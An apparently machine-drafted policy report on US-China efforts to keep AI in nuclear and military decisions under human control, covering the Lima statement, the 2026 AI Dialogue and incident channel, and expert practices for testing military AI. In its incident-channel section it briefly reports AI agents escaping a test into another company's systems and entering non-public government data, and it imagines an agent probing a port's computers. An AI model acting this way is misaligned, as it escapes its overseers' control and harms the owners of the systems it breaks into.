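*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that promises of human control may provide "little more than an illusion of safety". It favors a method used to regulate nuclear power stations, in which engineers map the chain of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. In the paper's example, an AI system reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the source data. If both fail, the false report leads to a recommendation to strike.

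Some invented figures show why this matters:

- The software reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years.
- Automatic checks miss one such error in 100.
- Operators miss one in 20 of the errors that get past the automatic checks.
- The leader acts on one in ten of the false warnings that remain.

The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or five in a million. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one in ten million as an example, so this system's risk would be 50 times the limit. If the operators come to trust the software and miss half of its errors instead of one in 20, the risk rises tenfold, even though the leader still makes the decision and the country still complies fully with the Lima statement.

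Saltini and Pan want China and the United States to agree on such limits and to study together how to estimate the risks. That would turn a principle into something close to test and evaluation. The estimates would be difficult because, while engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, nobody has much data on how leaders behave when they believe missiles are on the way. Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates may prove impossible, but they think finding this out would itself be useful.

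CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), co-written by the former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, argues that the danger of any use of AI depends on three things: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The Lima statement covers part of the first, the role of humans. In the false alarm, an independent radar that did not rely on the same software might help as much as an extra person. CNAS therefore asks for criteria on how and when to keep humans involved in "all nuclear-related processes", not just the final decision.

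### Whether it opened further talks

American officials valued the agreement mainly as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said in Lima, describing the larger risk as two nuclear powers that could not agree on "basically anything" about AI. He distinguished this kind of risk reduction from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal", but at the time he admitted that he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward, and that further steps would depend on Beijing.

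The statement led to little follow-up at first. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. This was partly because Washington lacked interest and partly because neither readout of the 2024 meeting assigned anyone to work on the statement.

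Some Americans still think AI in nuclear weapons is an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there might be more room for agreement on it than on other AI or nuclear questions, and the research centre has begun a project on what Beijing might accept. CNAS proposed in May 2026 that experts from both governments work out what implementation would look like "in concrete terms".

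### Sun Chenghao's proposals

Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sun Chenghao (2026) gave one of the more detailed Chinese answers in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He called the Lima consensus a "clear red line" and suggested both widening and deepening it. His article appeared on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre and does not commit the government.

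Sun proposes that China and the United States widen the pledge by encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and by promoting joint statements at the UN. The two countries could also extend it to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". Sun does not name these systems and would leave defining them to unofficial talks.

Britain and France have little to gain from joining the statement, because they accepted a stronger pledge in 2022. Adding Russia would be more useful. It told the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, so it might accept a short sentence like the one from Lima. It would probably resist anything more exact, since it has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no legal definition. A joint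 Chinese and American statement at the UN also looks possible only if it stays narrow, because neither country supported the broader resolution of December 2025.

Sun's ideas for deepening the pledge are more relevant to military safety. He wants the two sides to divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision-making, then identify the risks at each step. Saltini and Pan recommend something similar, but with numerical limits. For the false alarm, the two sides might agree that software may label a bright spot but that a human must compare it with another source before anyone tells the leader. They could discuss that rule without revealing what their satellites can detect.

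He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is "unrealistic", and that both countries should consider the technology's possible benefits and look for red lines they could both accept. He is probably right about the ban, because both militaries want faster and better warning, and a ban would be even harder to verify than a promise that humans will make the final decision. A Chinese government that agreed with him might also reject the 2022 wording for fear that "all actions" could one day be used to argue for keeping AI out of its warning systems.

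On military matters, Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they already share rather than rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", because transparency is difficult and trust is low. Under his approach, scholars and retired officers would start the risk assessment. But they do not know how either country's warning software works, so their assessment could only be general until serving officers joined.

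### Why China accepted this text

The Lima statement does not call for inspections or for China to disclose anything. That made the statement easy to accept, but it cannot fully explain why China did so, because China declined the Seoul document, which had no inspections either. The American declaration of 2023 did call for states to publish some information about how they complied.

The statement's narrower wording better explains why China agreed to it. China could promise that its leader would make the final decision without saying anything about the warning systems that would inform him. Those systems are among its most closely guarded secrets, and it may want to use more AI in them. A year later, China did not support the UN resolution, which also had broad wording, and this fits the explanation well.

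Status probably mattered to China too. In Lima the two presidents made the same commitment to each other, and China did not have to add its name to a list that Washington had started. Xi told Biden there that the two countries must "treat each other as equals". The arrangements also reflected this. Sullivan said Biden went to Xi's hotel because it was China's turn to host, and according to the Chinese overview, Xi met him "upon request".

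Finally, Xi made the commitment himself, so nobody had to obtain the PLA's consent, as they would have for the Seoul document, which diplomats had negotiated. The drawback is that officials below him have no published instructions on what the promise requires of them.

These explanations are hard to separate because China got the narrow wording, the equal standing and the leaders' meeting all at once. If the US president privately offered Xi a discussion of the assessment step, China's response would help show which mattered most. If China refused that too, it would more likely be objecting to the subject than to the setting.

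### Reaffirmations since 2024

China and the United States have each repeated parts of the principle separately. China's November 2025 arms control white paper called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", which is broader than the Lima sentence but less specific about nuclear decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This promise follows the 2022 standard rather than the Lima one, so the two governments still describe human control differently.

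Trump and Xi do not appear to have jointly repeated the Lima statement. The Chinese readout of their September 2026 meeting included the phrase "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 agreement, though the phrase does not mention nuclear weapons. In November, American officials described a wider understanding, reached in Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

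## The AI dialogue and summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, and in September to hold a regular AI Dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Trade and finance officials led the talks between the summits.

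| Date and place | China's account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May, Beijing | The leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | No matching statement when China announced the dialogue |
| 20 September, New York | The trade teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" | The talks were "very successful"; US officials proposed a way to report AI incidents |
| 23–25 September, Washington | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" |
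| November exchange, as described beforehand | Risks and benefits of AI | Testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, incident alerts |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | The two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Bessent, the next day) |

### From Beijing to New York

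The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presented the Beijing summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on AI talks. Fudan University (2026) gave an optimistic Chinese view the following week, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". But the leaders had agreed only to hold talks, and the first session was four months away.

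Some Chinese commentators doubted American motives, according to Asia Times (2026). They argued that Washington wanted to discuss AI at the September summit because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The dates don't fit this theory very well, since Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months before those partnerships. The commentators also correctly predicted tighter American controls on Chinese AI.

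The talks began on 20 September as part of a trade negotiation. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) discusses AI only in its last sentence. According to Chinese state television's account of a later briefing, He and Bessent also led the AI discussion. A commerce ministry spokesman promised to stay in close touch about further work under the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

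Lonergan writes that US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of "AI-related national security incidents". Within a week, both governments had announced a channel, whereas the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Officials had probably prepared the channel before the New York meeting, and it was easier to agree on quickly because it has no published procedure. Still, China accepted an American idea about AI safety without visible delay.

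Neither government used the phrase "national security" to describe the channel. The new wording is broader but leaves unclear whether the two sides would use the channel for a military accident.

### The September state visit

At the White House on 24 September, Xi sounded more interested in restraint than Trump. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi's remark committed him to little, since he had said much the same in Shanghai in July. But Trump's position makes it hard to blame Beijing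 alone for the modest results.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described China's one-page statement as "light on details". Xinhua's list of eight results puts the AI Dialogue and the incident channel together in the seventh item, while the planned memorandum on military crises appears in a separate paragraph after the list. China thus presented AI incidents and military crises as different subjects.

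The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American "choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and China still uses "AI" in its own texts. The difference could matter because an American official might think the channel did not cover software that distinguishes ferries from warships, which is AI but which few people would call super intelligence.

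### The November exchange

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had described Washington's aims for the exchange in a speech a week earlier, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's Chinese-language service said in a headline that the two countries had launched a new round of talks, but the article covered only what Bessent said in the speech.

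It is unclear whether the exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Chinese broadcaster Phoenix Television, in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), also reported that the Americans planned to focus on superintelligence while there. The governments may therefore have treated the summit as the November round. It is not known who attended for either side, or whether the PLA or the Pentagon took part.

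The agenda Bessent described did not explicitly include military AI. Testing models before release mainly concerns companies that sell chatbots and coding agents. Keeping human judgement in command could also apply to weapons, and Bessent's later claim suggests that the presidents did discuss weapons. Even if they did, their discussion would be very different from one among people who know how the weapons work.

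The two militaries' crisis communication group, which is responsible for handling military accidents, also met that month. It apparently did not discuss AI, which neither side's account of the meeting mentions. The officials responsible for the AI talks had no evident knowledge of military accidents.

### Bessent's claim about military decisions

Bessent made his claim in a television interview on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

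- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version is much broader than the other two. The table gives a plausible reading of how each would apply to four cases.

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launching a major operation |
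|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences fire automatically at an incoming missile | Requires a human | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A drone ship fires at a ferry that it has identified as a warship | Requires a human | Unclear | Probably doesn't apply |
| Software starts a cyberattack on a country's power grid | Requires a human | Probably requires a human | Probably requires a human |
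| A general orders a week of drone strikes, and software picks every target | Requires a human for each target | Unclear | The general's order is enough |

Bessent did not define "major", which could refer to the number of weapons, the damage they do or the risk of a wider war. A single missile fired at a ferry is a small action by number of weapons, but possibly a very large one by the risk of a wider war. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each shot, watches a screen or wrote the plan a month earlier.

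China's account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention military decisions, and no joint written text from Shenzhen contains Bessent's claim. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI, but also that Trump said the leaders had not gone into a specific definition of superintelligence.

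Xi probably said something close to what Bessent reported. China's 2025 arms control white paper had already called for human control of all relevant weapons systems, so Xi would have had little reason to refuse. China's silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because after Lima its main readout left out a sentence on military AI that its foreign ministry confirmed the next day.

But Bessent had reasons to make the agreement sound firm. The trip had produced no announced trade deal, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements. In September, the White House had also reported an agreement on the term "super intelligence," which China described as an American choice. Xi may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, and the Americans may have applied it to weapons.

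If China confirmed it, the Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima statement because it would extend to conventional weapons. For now, it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy because the claim comes from one American official, while both governments published the Lima sentence. Confirmation by China's defence ministry would be especially useful.

### Trade officials in charge

Leaving AI to the trade teams has given it more senior attention. A vice premier led the Chinese delegation in New York, whereas the head of a foreign ministry department led it in Geneva in 2024. On the American side, Bessent sits in Trump's cabinet and went with him to Shenzhen. The trade teams also meet often: the New York talks were their eighth round, and the Geneva dialogue was held only once.

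The trade channel may also be less vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan. In 2022 and 2024, China cancelled or suspended talks on military affairs, arms control and several civilian issues, but not on trade. An AI dialogue within the trade consultations might survive an arms sale to Taiwan that would halt military talks, but it is more exposed to tariff disputes. In September, the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future probably depends on a fourth summit in Miami in mid-December.

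The arrangement also links AI safety more closely to the dispute over chips. In Geneva the Chinese delegation raised export controls, which the Americans had refused to negotiate. Bessent now talks about both subjects, and in his interview he moved from military decisions to Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Washington could conceivably ease some controls in exchange for Beijing sharing more about testing.

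But Bessent does not decide chip policy alone. The Commerce Department enforces the controls, and he had disagreed publicly with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, about them. Bessent also said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which does not sound like an offer to trade chip access for it. Many Americans would object to letting China have chips that could strengthen the PLA in exchange for safety measures.

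On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had advised against taking this kind of step immediately before a dialogue. Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI risks, so new chip controls do not necessarily end China's interest in talking, though they may still strain relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

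The main weakness of the trade channel is its lack of military expertise. He Lifeng and Bessent can agree that a human should take part in major military actions, but they are unlikely to know what a particular drone does when it loses its radio link, and such details determine whether a human can take part at all. He Lifeng also cannot order the PLA to disclose how it tests a drone ship, and Bessent has no such authority over the Pentagon.

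### How the incident channel could work

Bessent has said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI models. According to EconoTimes, public documents do not specify who would staff the channel, what each side must report or what should happen after an alert.

#### What counts as an incident

Xiao suggests a fairly long list: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. Two recent cases show how hard it would be to decide which incidents warrant a call. In one, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open model helped to contain it. In the other, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian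 health statistics service during an exercise in June 2026. Both were serious failures of control, but neither did any reported damage in China, so Washington could reasonably think it had no obligation to call Beijing about either.

A low threshold may fill the channel with reports of minor faults and will reveal each company's mistakes to a rival government. A high threshold would mean very few calls, so the people answering them would get little practice.

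If a US Navy drone ship strayed towards a Chinese port because of a software failure, the naval channels would be the obvious place to report it, but they deal with encounters between ships and aircraft, and their staff may not be able to explain a software fault. The governments have not said whether the AI channel would pass such a case to the naval channels.

#### Who calls whom, and how fast

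Xiao's emergency contact points would be in government agencies, but the first people to notice a problem would often work for a company, so the warning would have to pass through several people.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing the computers of a Chinese port at six in the morning, Beijing time. The company notices after an hour and takes three hours to brief Washington, where officials need two more to decide whether to call Beijing. Beijing hears at noon, after the port's defenders have spent six hours watching what looks like an American cyberattack. If the company could alert both governments' contacts as soon as it noticed, Beijing would know by seven.

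Even the faster version of the channel would not help a crew with only a few minutes to decide whether a ship is a ferry or a warship. If the crew attacked a ferry by mistake, the channel could help explain the accident and perhaps prevent retaliation, but only testing and training could prevent the mistake.

The new channel also works only if somebody answers, and nobody answered the Pentagon's hotline call during the 2023 balloon crisis. The two sides could test the channel with little effort by exchanging a routine message every week.

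#### What happens after an alert

An alert is useful only if the other government believes it. A state that had launched a real cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and officials receiving a warning would know this. The sender could make its account more credible by including details the other side can check, such as the internet addresses the agent used and when it started. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information of this kind, though he expects distrust to hinder it.

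Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article, a technical failure could therefore still look like an attack. Each side might also prefer to say nothing, since a report could reveal what a secret model can do.

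### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan considers the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures. She does not count them as arms control because they include no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them.

This reading helps explain why Trump could accept them. He opposes guardrails, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A phone line does not stop an American company from building anything. China gave up equally little, so its agreement provides almost no evidence about whether it would accept limits on its weapons or show anyone how it tests them.

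Lonergan draws on the history of similar measures between the United States and the Soviet Union, but thinks that the rivalry with China and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities. One difficulty is probably that AI failures are hard to see. When a Cold War government announced a missile test, the other side could confirm the notice by watching the launch. If China reported that a model had behaved dangerously inside a laboratory, Washington might have no way to check, and it would have no way to know about incidents that China had not reported.

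The channel will be better evidence of China's willingness to cooperate once someone has used it. A Chinese warning about a Chinese model would be especially strong evidence, because Beijing would be admitting a failure to its main rival.

### An agenda written in Washington

Much of the detail in this account comes from American officials, and Xiao thinks Beijing is partly responsible for this. She writes that China has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement but has not published an agenda, which has allowed the United States to shape many of the proposed topics and much of the international narrative.

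Her criticism, published in early September, still applied in November. Bessent listed testing, human judgement and incident alerts, while China's public summary of the dialogue included no specific areas of work. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. According to 凤凰网, he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences, but did not set out a plan for the AI talks.

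China's silence fits three explanations about equally well. Its officials may be waiting on purpose. If they believe, as some commentators do, that Washington needs the dialogue more, they can let the Americans make proposals and ask for something in return. Or perhaps no Chinese agency has the authority to write an agenda, since the subject concerns the trade, foreign affairs and technology ministries as well as the PLA. Or Beijing may care mostly about chips, which it can raise in trade talks anyway.

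In Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to set up systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning and responding to emergencies. An incident channel would fit that description, so Chinese officials could propose how to run one without a new policy.

Xiao proposes a fuller agenda. She considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising place to begin, and child protection and employment the least sensitive topics. For malfunctions of advanced models, she suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation and testing methods. She does not suggest discussing weapons. Even a Chinese scholar who wants Beijing to be more ambitious evidently expects the official talks to stay with civilian AI at first.

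## The 2024 expert paper on testing military AI

Xiao would limit official talks to civilian AI at first, but American and Chinese experts have already worked together unofficially on how to test military AI. In December 2024, they and experts from India and Europe completed a white paper with 22 recommendations, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*. The group had discussed and revised it for nearly two years in a Track 2 dialogue, according to CNAS, which co-hosted the talks with INHR, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The experts agreed on much of how a military should test AI, but they did not recommend sharing test data, holding joint trials or admitting inspectors. No government has adopted their recommendations.

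### Who took part

The best-known American participant is Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Neither CNAS's summary nor DefenseScoop's report on a May 2024 meeting in Thailand names any of the Chinese participants or their institutions. CNAS lists the professions of people at earlier meetings, including former officials with military and intelligence backgrounds, but does not match them to countries.

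INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, a later product of the same dialogue, mentions retired generals among experts from 13 countries. Some of the generals may have come from the PLA, but the list does not show which countries they were from.

*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by the funder Founders Pledge, offers the best clue to a Chinese partner. It names INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) as organisers of a session on AI and biological risks. The Thailand meeting covered both testing and biological risks, so CACDA may have helped with both, but that is a guess. CACDA's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, is also a trustee of the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR (2026).

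### How the talks came to testing

When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides were "talking past each other" until they wrote their definitions down. For example, an American might say "system" where the Chinese word translated as "platform".

He probably meant the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, since it also came from Chinese, American and international experts. The centre wanted to find out whether the experts could agree on "principles and limitations" for AI weapons. CNAS describes the goal of the testing paper in almost the same words, but with "practices" instead of "limitations". The group may have found it easier to agree on how to test weapons than on which ones to give up.

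A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants initially preferred broad principles. The organisers then ran a role-play in which a faulty algorithm caused one fictional country's weapon to hit another's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants quickly saw that neither government would believe the other's claim of an accident without extensive earlier work on safety standards and openness. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". That is one American's impression, but the group later wrote a paper much more detailed than China's official statements on military AI.

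### Why AI is harder to test than a gun

Engineers who fire a gun at 0°C and 40°C can usually estimate how it will perform at 20°C, because metal and powder change gradually with temperature. Image-recognition software may be less predictable. It might identify a ferry correctly at five and seven kilometres but misidentify it at six, because sunlight on the windows happens to resemble a radar mast. Nobody can find the mistake by reading the program, because the software learned its rules from pictures.

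Retraining adds to the difficulty, because an update that helps the software recognise frigates may make it worse at recognising ferries. CNAS's summary therefore recommends testing throughout a system's life, with designers, testers and users working together. It also recommends trials in which an independent team attacks the data and the model.

The United States has not solved these problems either, so Chinese experts in the dialogue were not simply learning a finished American method. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the American military has decades of experience preventing accidents with traditional software. But making machine learning reliable enough for decisions about the use of force is a newer challenge, and the Pentagon has devoted significant resources to it.

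### A ship recogniser in clear weather and in haze

In a hypothetical example, a navy tests its ship-recognition software on 1,000 clear pictures, half of warships and half of civilian ships. The software labels 990 correctly, so the navy rates it 99 per cent accurate. The navy then installs it on a destroyer in a busy strait, where 1,000 ships pass in a week and only ten are warships.

| Conditions in the strait | Civilian ships labelled as warships (of 990) | Warships recognised (of 10) | Share of "warship" alerts that are wrong |
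|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Haze | 99 | 8 | 93% |
| Haze, with some warships disguised as ferries | 99 | 4 | 96% |

In clear weather the software is as accurate as it was in the trial, but half of its warship alerts are wrong because the strait has many more civilian ships to mislabel than the trial did. In haze, more than nine in ten alerts are wrong. The disguises add no false alerts, but they cut the number of warships the software recognises from eight to four.

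Following the first of the 22 practices would have exposed the problem. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to those in which the system will operate. For this navy, that means hazy pictures from the strait, with a realistic mix of ships. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a longer version of the list, acknowledges that such data may be scarce, partly because an enemy will try to stop anyone from collecting it. It allows synthetic data as a supplement and calls for records of where the data came from and who handled it.

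The experts also want tests of edge cases, the rare situations at the limits of what a system can handle. The navy might test the software on a ferry painted grey, or on two ships that overlap on the screen. A "red team" would try to fool the software with disguises before an enemy did.

The navy cannot photograph every kind of ship in every kind of haze, so it will also use simulation. Under the experts' proposal, the navy would decide in advance when to rely on simulation and how to check it. If the simulator predicts that the software will mislabel 4 in 100 civilian ships in haze, but the software mislabels 10 in 100 in a trial at sea, the simulated haze is too easy. Until engineers fix it, the navy has little reason to trust the simulator's prediction for a dust storm that nobody has photographed.

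A trial should also include the operators. With plenty of time, they might catch 90 of the 99 false alerts in a hazy week, leaving nine civilian ships labelled as warships. If the alerts came in bunches, with three minutes for each, they might catch only 50 and leave 49. The practice on human-machine teaming calls for testing how well people can supervise the system under operational conditions. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) reports that military testing has tended to focus on the technical product and neglect how operators work with it.

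The crew also needs to know the results. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a report on a panel at the Seoul summit, Helmer (2024) says that the way testers communicate results to users is key to decisions about risk. Sailors told only that the software was 99 per cent accurate would trust it far too much in haze.

The experts would also want the navy to look for new hazards before using the software in a new place, and to check it regularly afterwards. The software's performance could fall even if nobody changed it, for example because a ferry company introduced a new design that it misidentified.

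Finally, the experts call for tests of "rollback" and "failsafe" modes. After a bad update, the crew could restore the previous version. In thick haze, the software could mark every ship as unidentified. The navy would also have to test for dangers that a failsafe mode can create. A crew that has come to depend on the labels may be slow without them, and an enemy could lay smoke to switch the recogniser off.

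### What the 22 practices cover

The longer version arranges the practices roughly by stage, from design to deployment to international standards. The table groups them by who would have to carry them out.

| Group | Practices |
|---|---|
| Technical methods (9) | Realistic data; choosing methods according to how well people can understand the system; edge cases and failsafe modes; simulation; human-machine teaming; special checks for large language models; testing the whole system as well as its parts; finding catastrophic errors; checking performance after deployment |
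| Duties inside one state (7) | Planning tests from the start of design; testing throughout a system's life; reporting results to commanders and others who need them; making legal review possible; looking for new hazards before a change of use; managing data; coordinating with civilian standards |
| Exchange between states and possible rules (6) | Sharing lessons; investigating serious incidents; publishing parts of testing policy; a role for the UN; binding rules; precaution |

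A government could carry out the first 16 on its own. The other six relate most directly to cooperation between China and the United States.

The paper recommends that governments discuss what they have learned from building and fielding military AI, including their test standards and how testing can reduce accidents. The longer version also suggests training programmes that bring in technical, military, political and legal experts.

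**Investigating serious incidents.** Governments and international agencies should consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations, and for fixing the cause. The longer version lists what such standards might settle:

- how serious an incident must be to justify an investigation
- whether investigators from outside the country could take part in it or lead it
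- who may see classified information about the system
- how much the public and other governments will learn

The experts did not answer these questions. The former official told DefenseScoop that China and the United States would each probably refuse to let the other lead an inquiry into its military. The official thought the problem was how each country could still trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. A regular meeting might help. Godek and Elmgren propose one in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, drawing on the two militaries' maritime talks. They argue that such dialogues last when they are regular and narrow in scope, and when both sides see some value in attending.

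The paper recommends that states publish parts of their testing policy. The longer version suggests publishing the criteria for judging how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident could be, along with the standards for legal review. It adds "where possible given national security considerations", which would let a secretive military publish very little.

The 2024 expert paper recommends that governments consider what part the UN or other expert bodies might play in setting technical standards or regulating military AI. Governments have since made a small start. In June 2026, UN members and non-governmental organisations held the first exchange on military AI under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

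The experts said governments should consider which practices could become part of a legally or politically binding agreement, and how to enforce it. They did not name any such practices.

As a precaution, the experts recommended that states respond to disputed or unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience with military AI. A military that followed this advice might delay a weapon by months or years. The experts did not say how long a pause should last or who should decide when to end it.

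### Agreeing on methods and sharing results

A military can explain how it decides whether a test is good enough without revealing how its software performed. Under a simple statistical rule, if software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. The navy would therefore need about 300 trials without a mistake to show that the recogniser mislabels fewer than 1 in 100 ferries in haze, and about 3,000 to show that it mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000. Using 300 frames from a video of one ferry would not count as 300 trials, because the frames are not independent.

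China and the United States could both adopt this rule, and neither would learn whether the other's software had passed.

| Subject | A method the two could agree on | A result each would want to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Haze | How many hazy pictures a trial needs | The range at which the software starts to fail |
| Deception | An independent team must try to fool the system | Which disguises worked |
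| Crew | Measure how often operators correct a wrong label under time pressure | How often they failed to |
| Failsafe mode | Test what happens when the system stops labelling ships | The conditions that make it stop |

All 22 practices are compatible with keeping such results secret.

Agreement on methods also does not settle how safe a weapon has to be. The former official recalled that in one session a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans were astonished that anyone would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. The Chinese speaker asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former official thought this might have been a joke but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

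The 22 practices do not settle that argument. Under the longer version, errors by generative AI in weapons and critical decision support should be "within negligible limits", and each military would set those limits for itself. Two navies could both claim to follow the list even if one accepted one error in 1,000 and the other accepted one in four, although few people would call one in four negligible.

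Shared testing methods also wouldn't solve the problem in the role-play. If an American drone ship fired on a Chinese ferry, Beijing could read the US Navy's published rules for testing the ship, but it wouldn't know whether the Navy had followed them or whether the ship had passed.

### What Chinese agreement shows

Chinese experts accepted some ideas that go further than anything Chinese officials have offered. They agreed that states should publish parts of their testing policy, whereas Li Chijiang promised "policy transparency" in Spain without mentioning the PLA's test rules. They also helped write a text that raises foreign involvement in accident investigations, though only as a question. Evidently Chinese experts can discuss these subjects with Americans and write about them together.

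The Chinese experts' agreement on technical methods is less surprising, because Chinese engineers already ask for better data, simulation and test standards in their own journals. China gave up very little by accepting the same ideas in an international paper. The PLA could use these methods to build better weapons without sharing anything.

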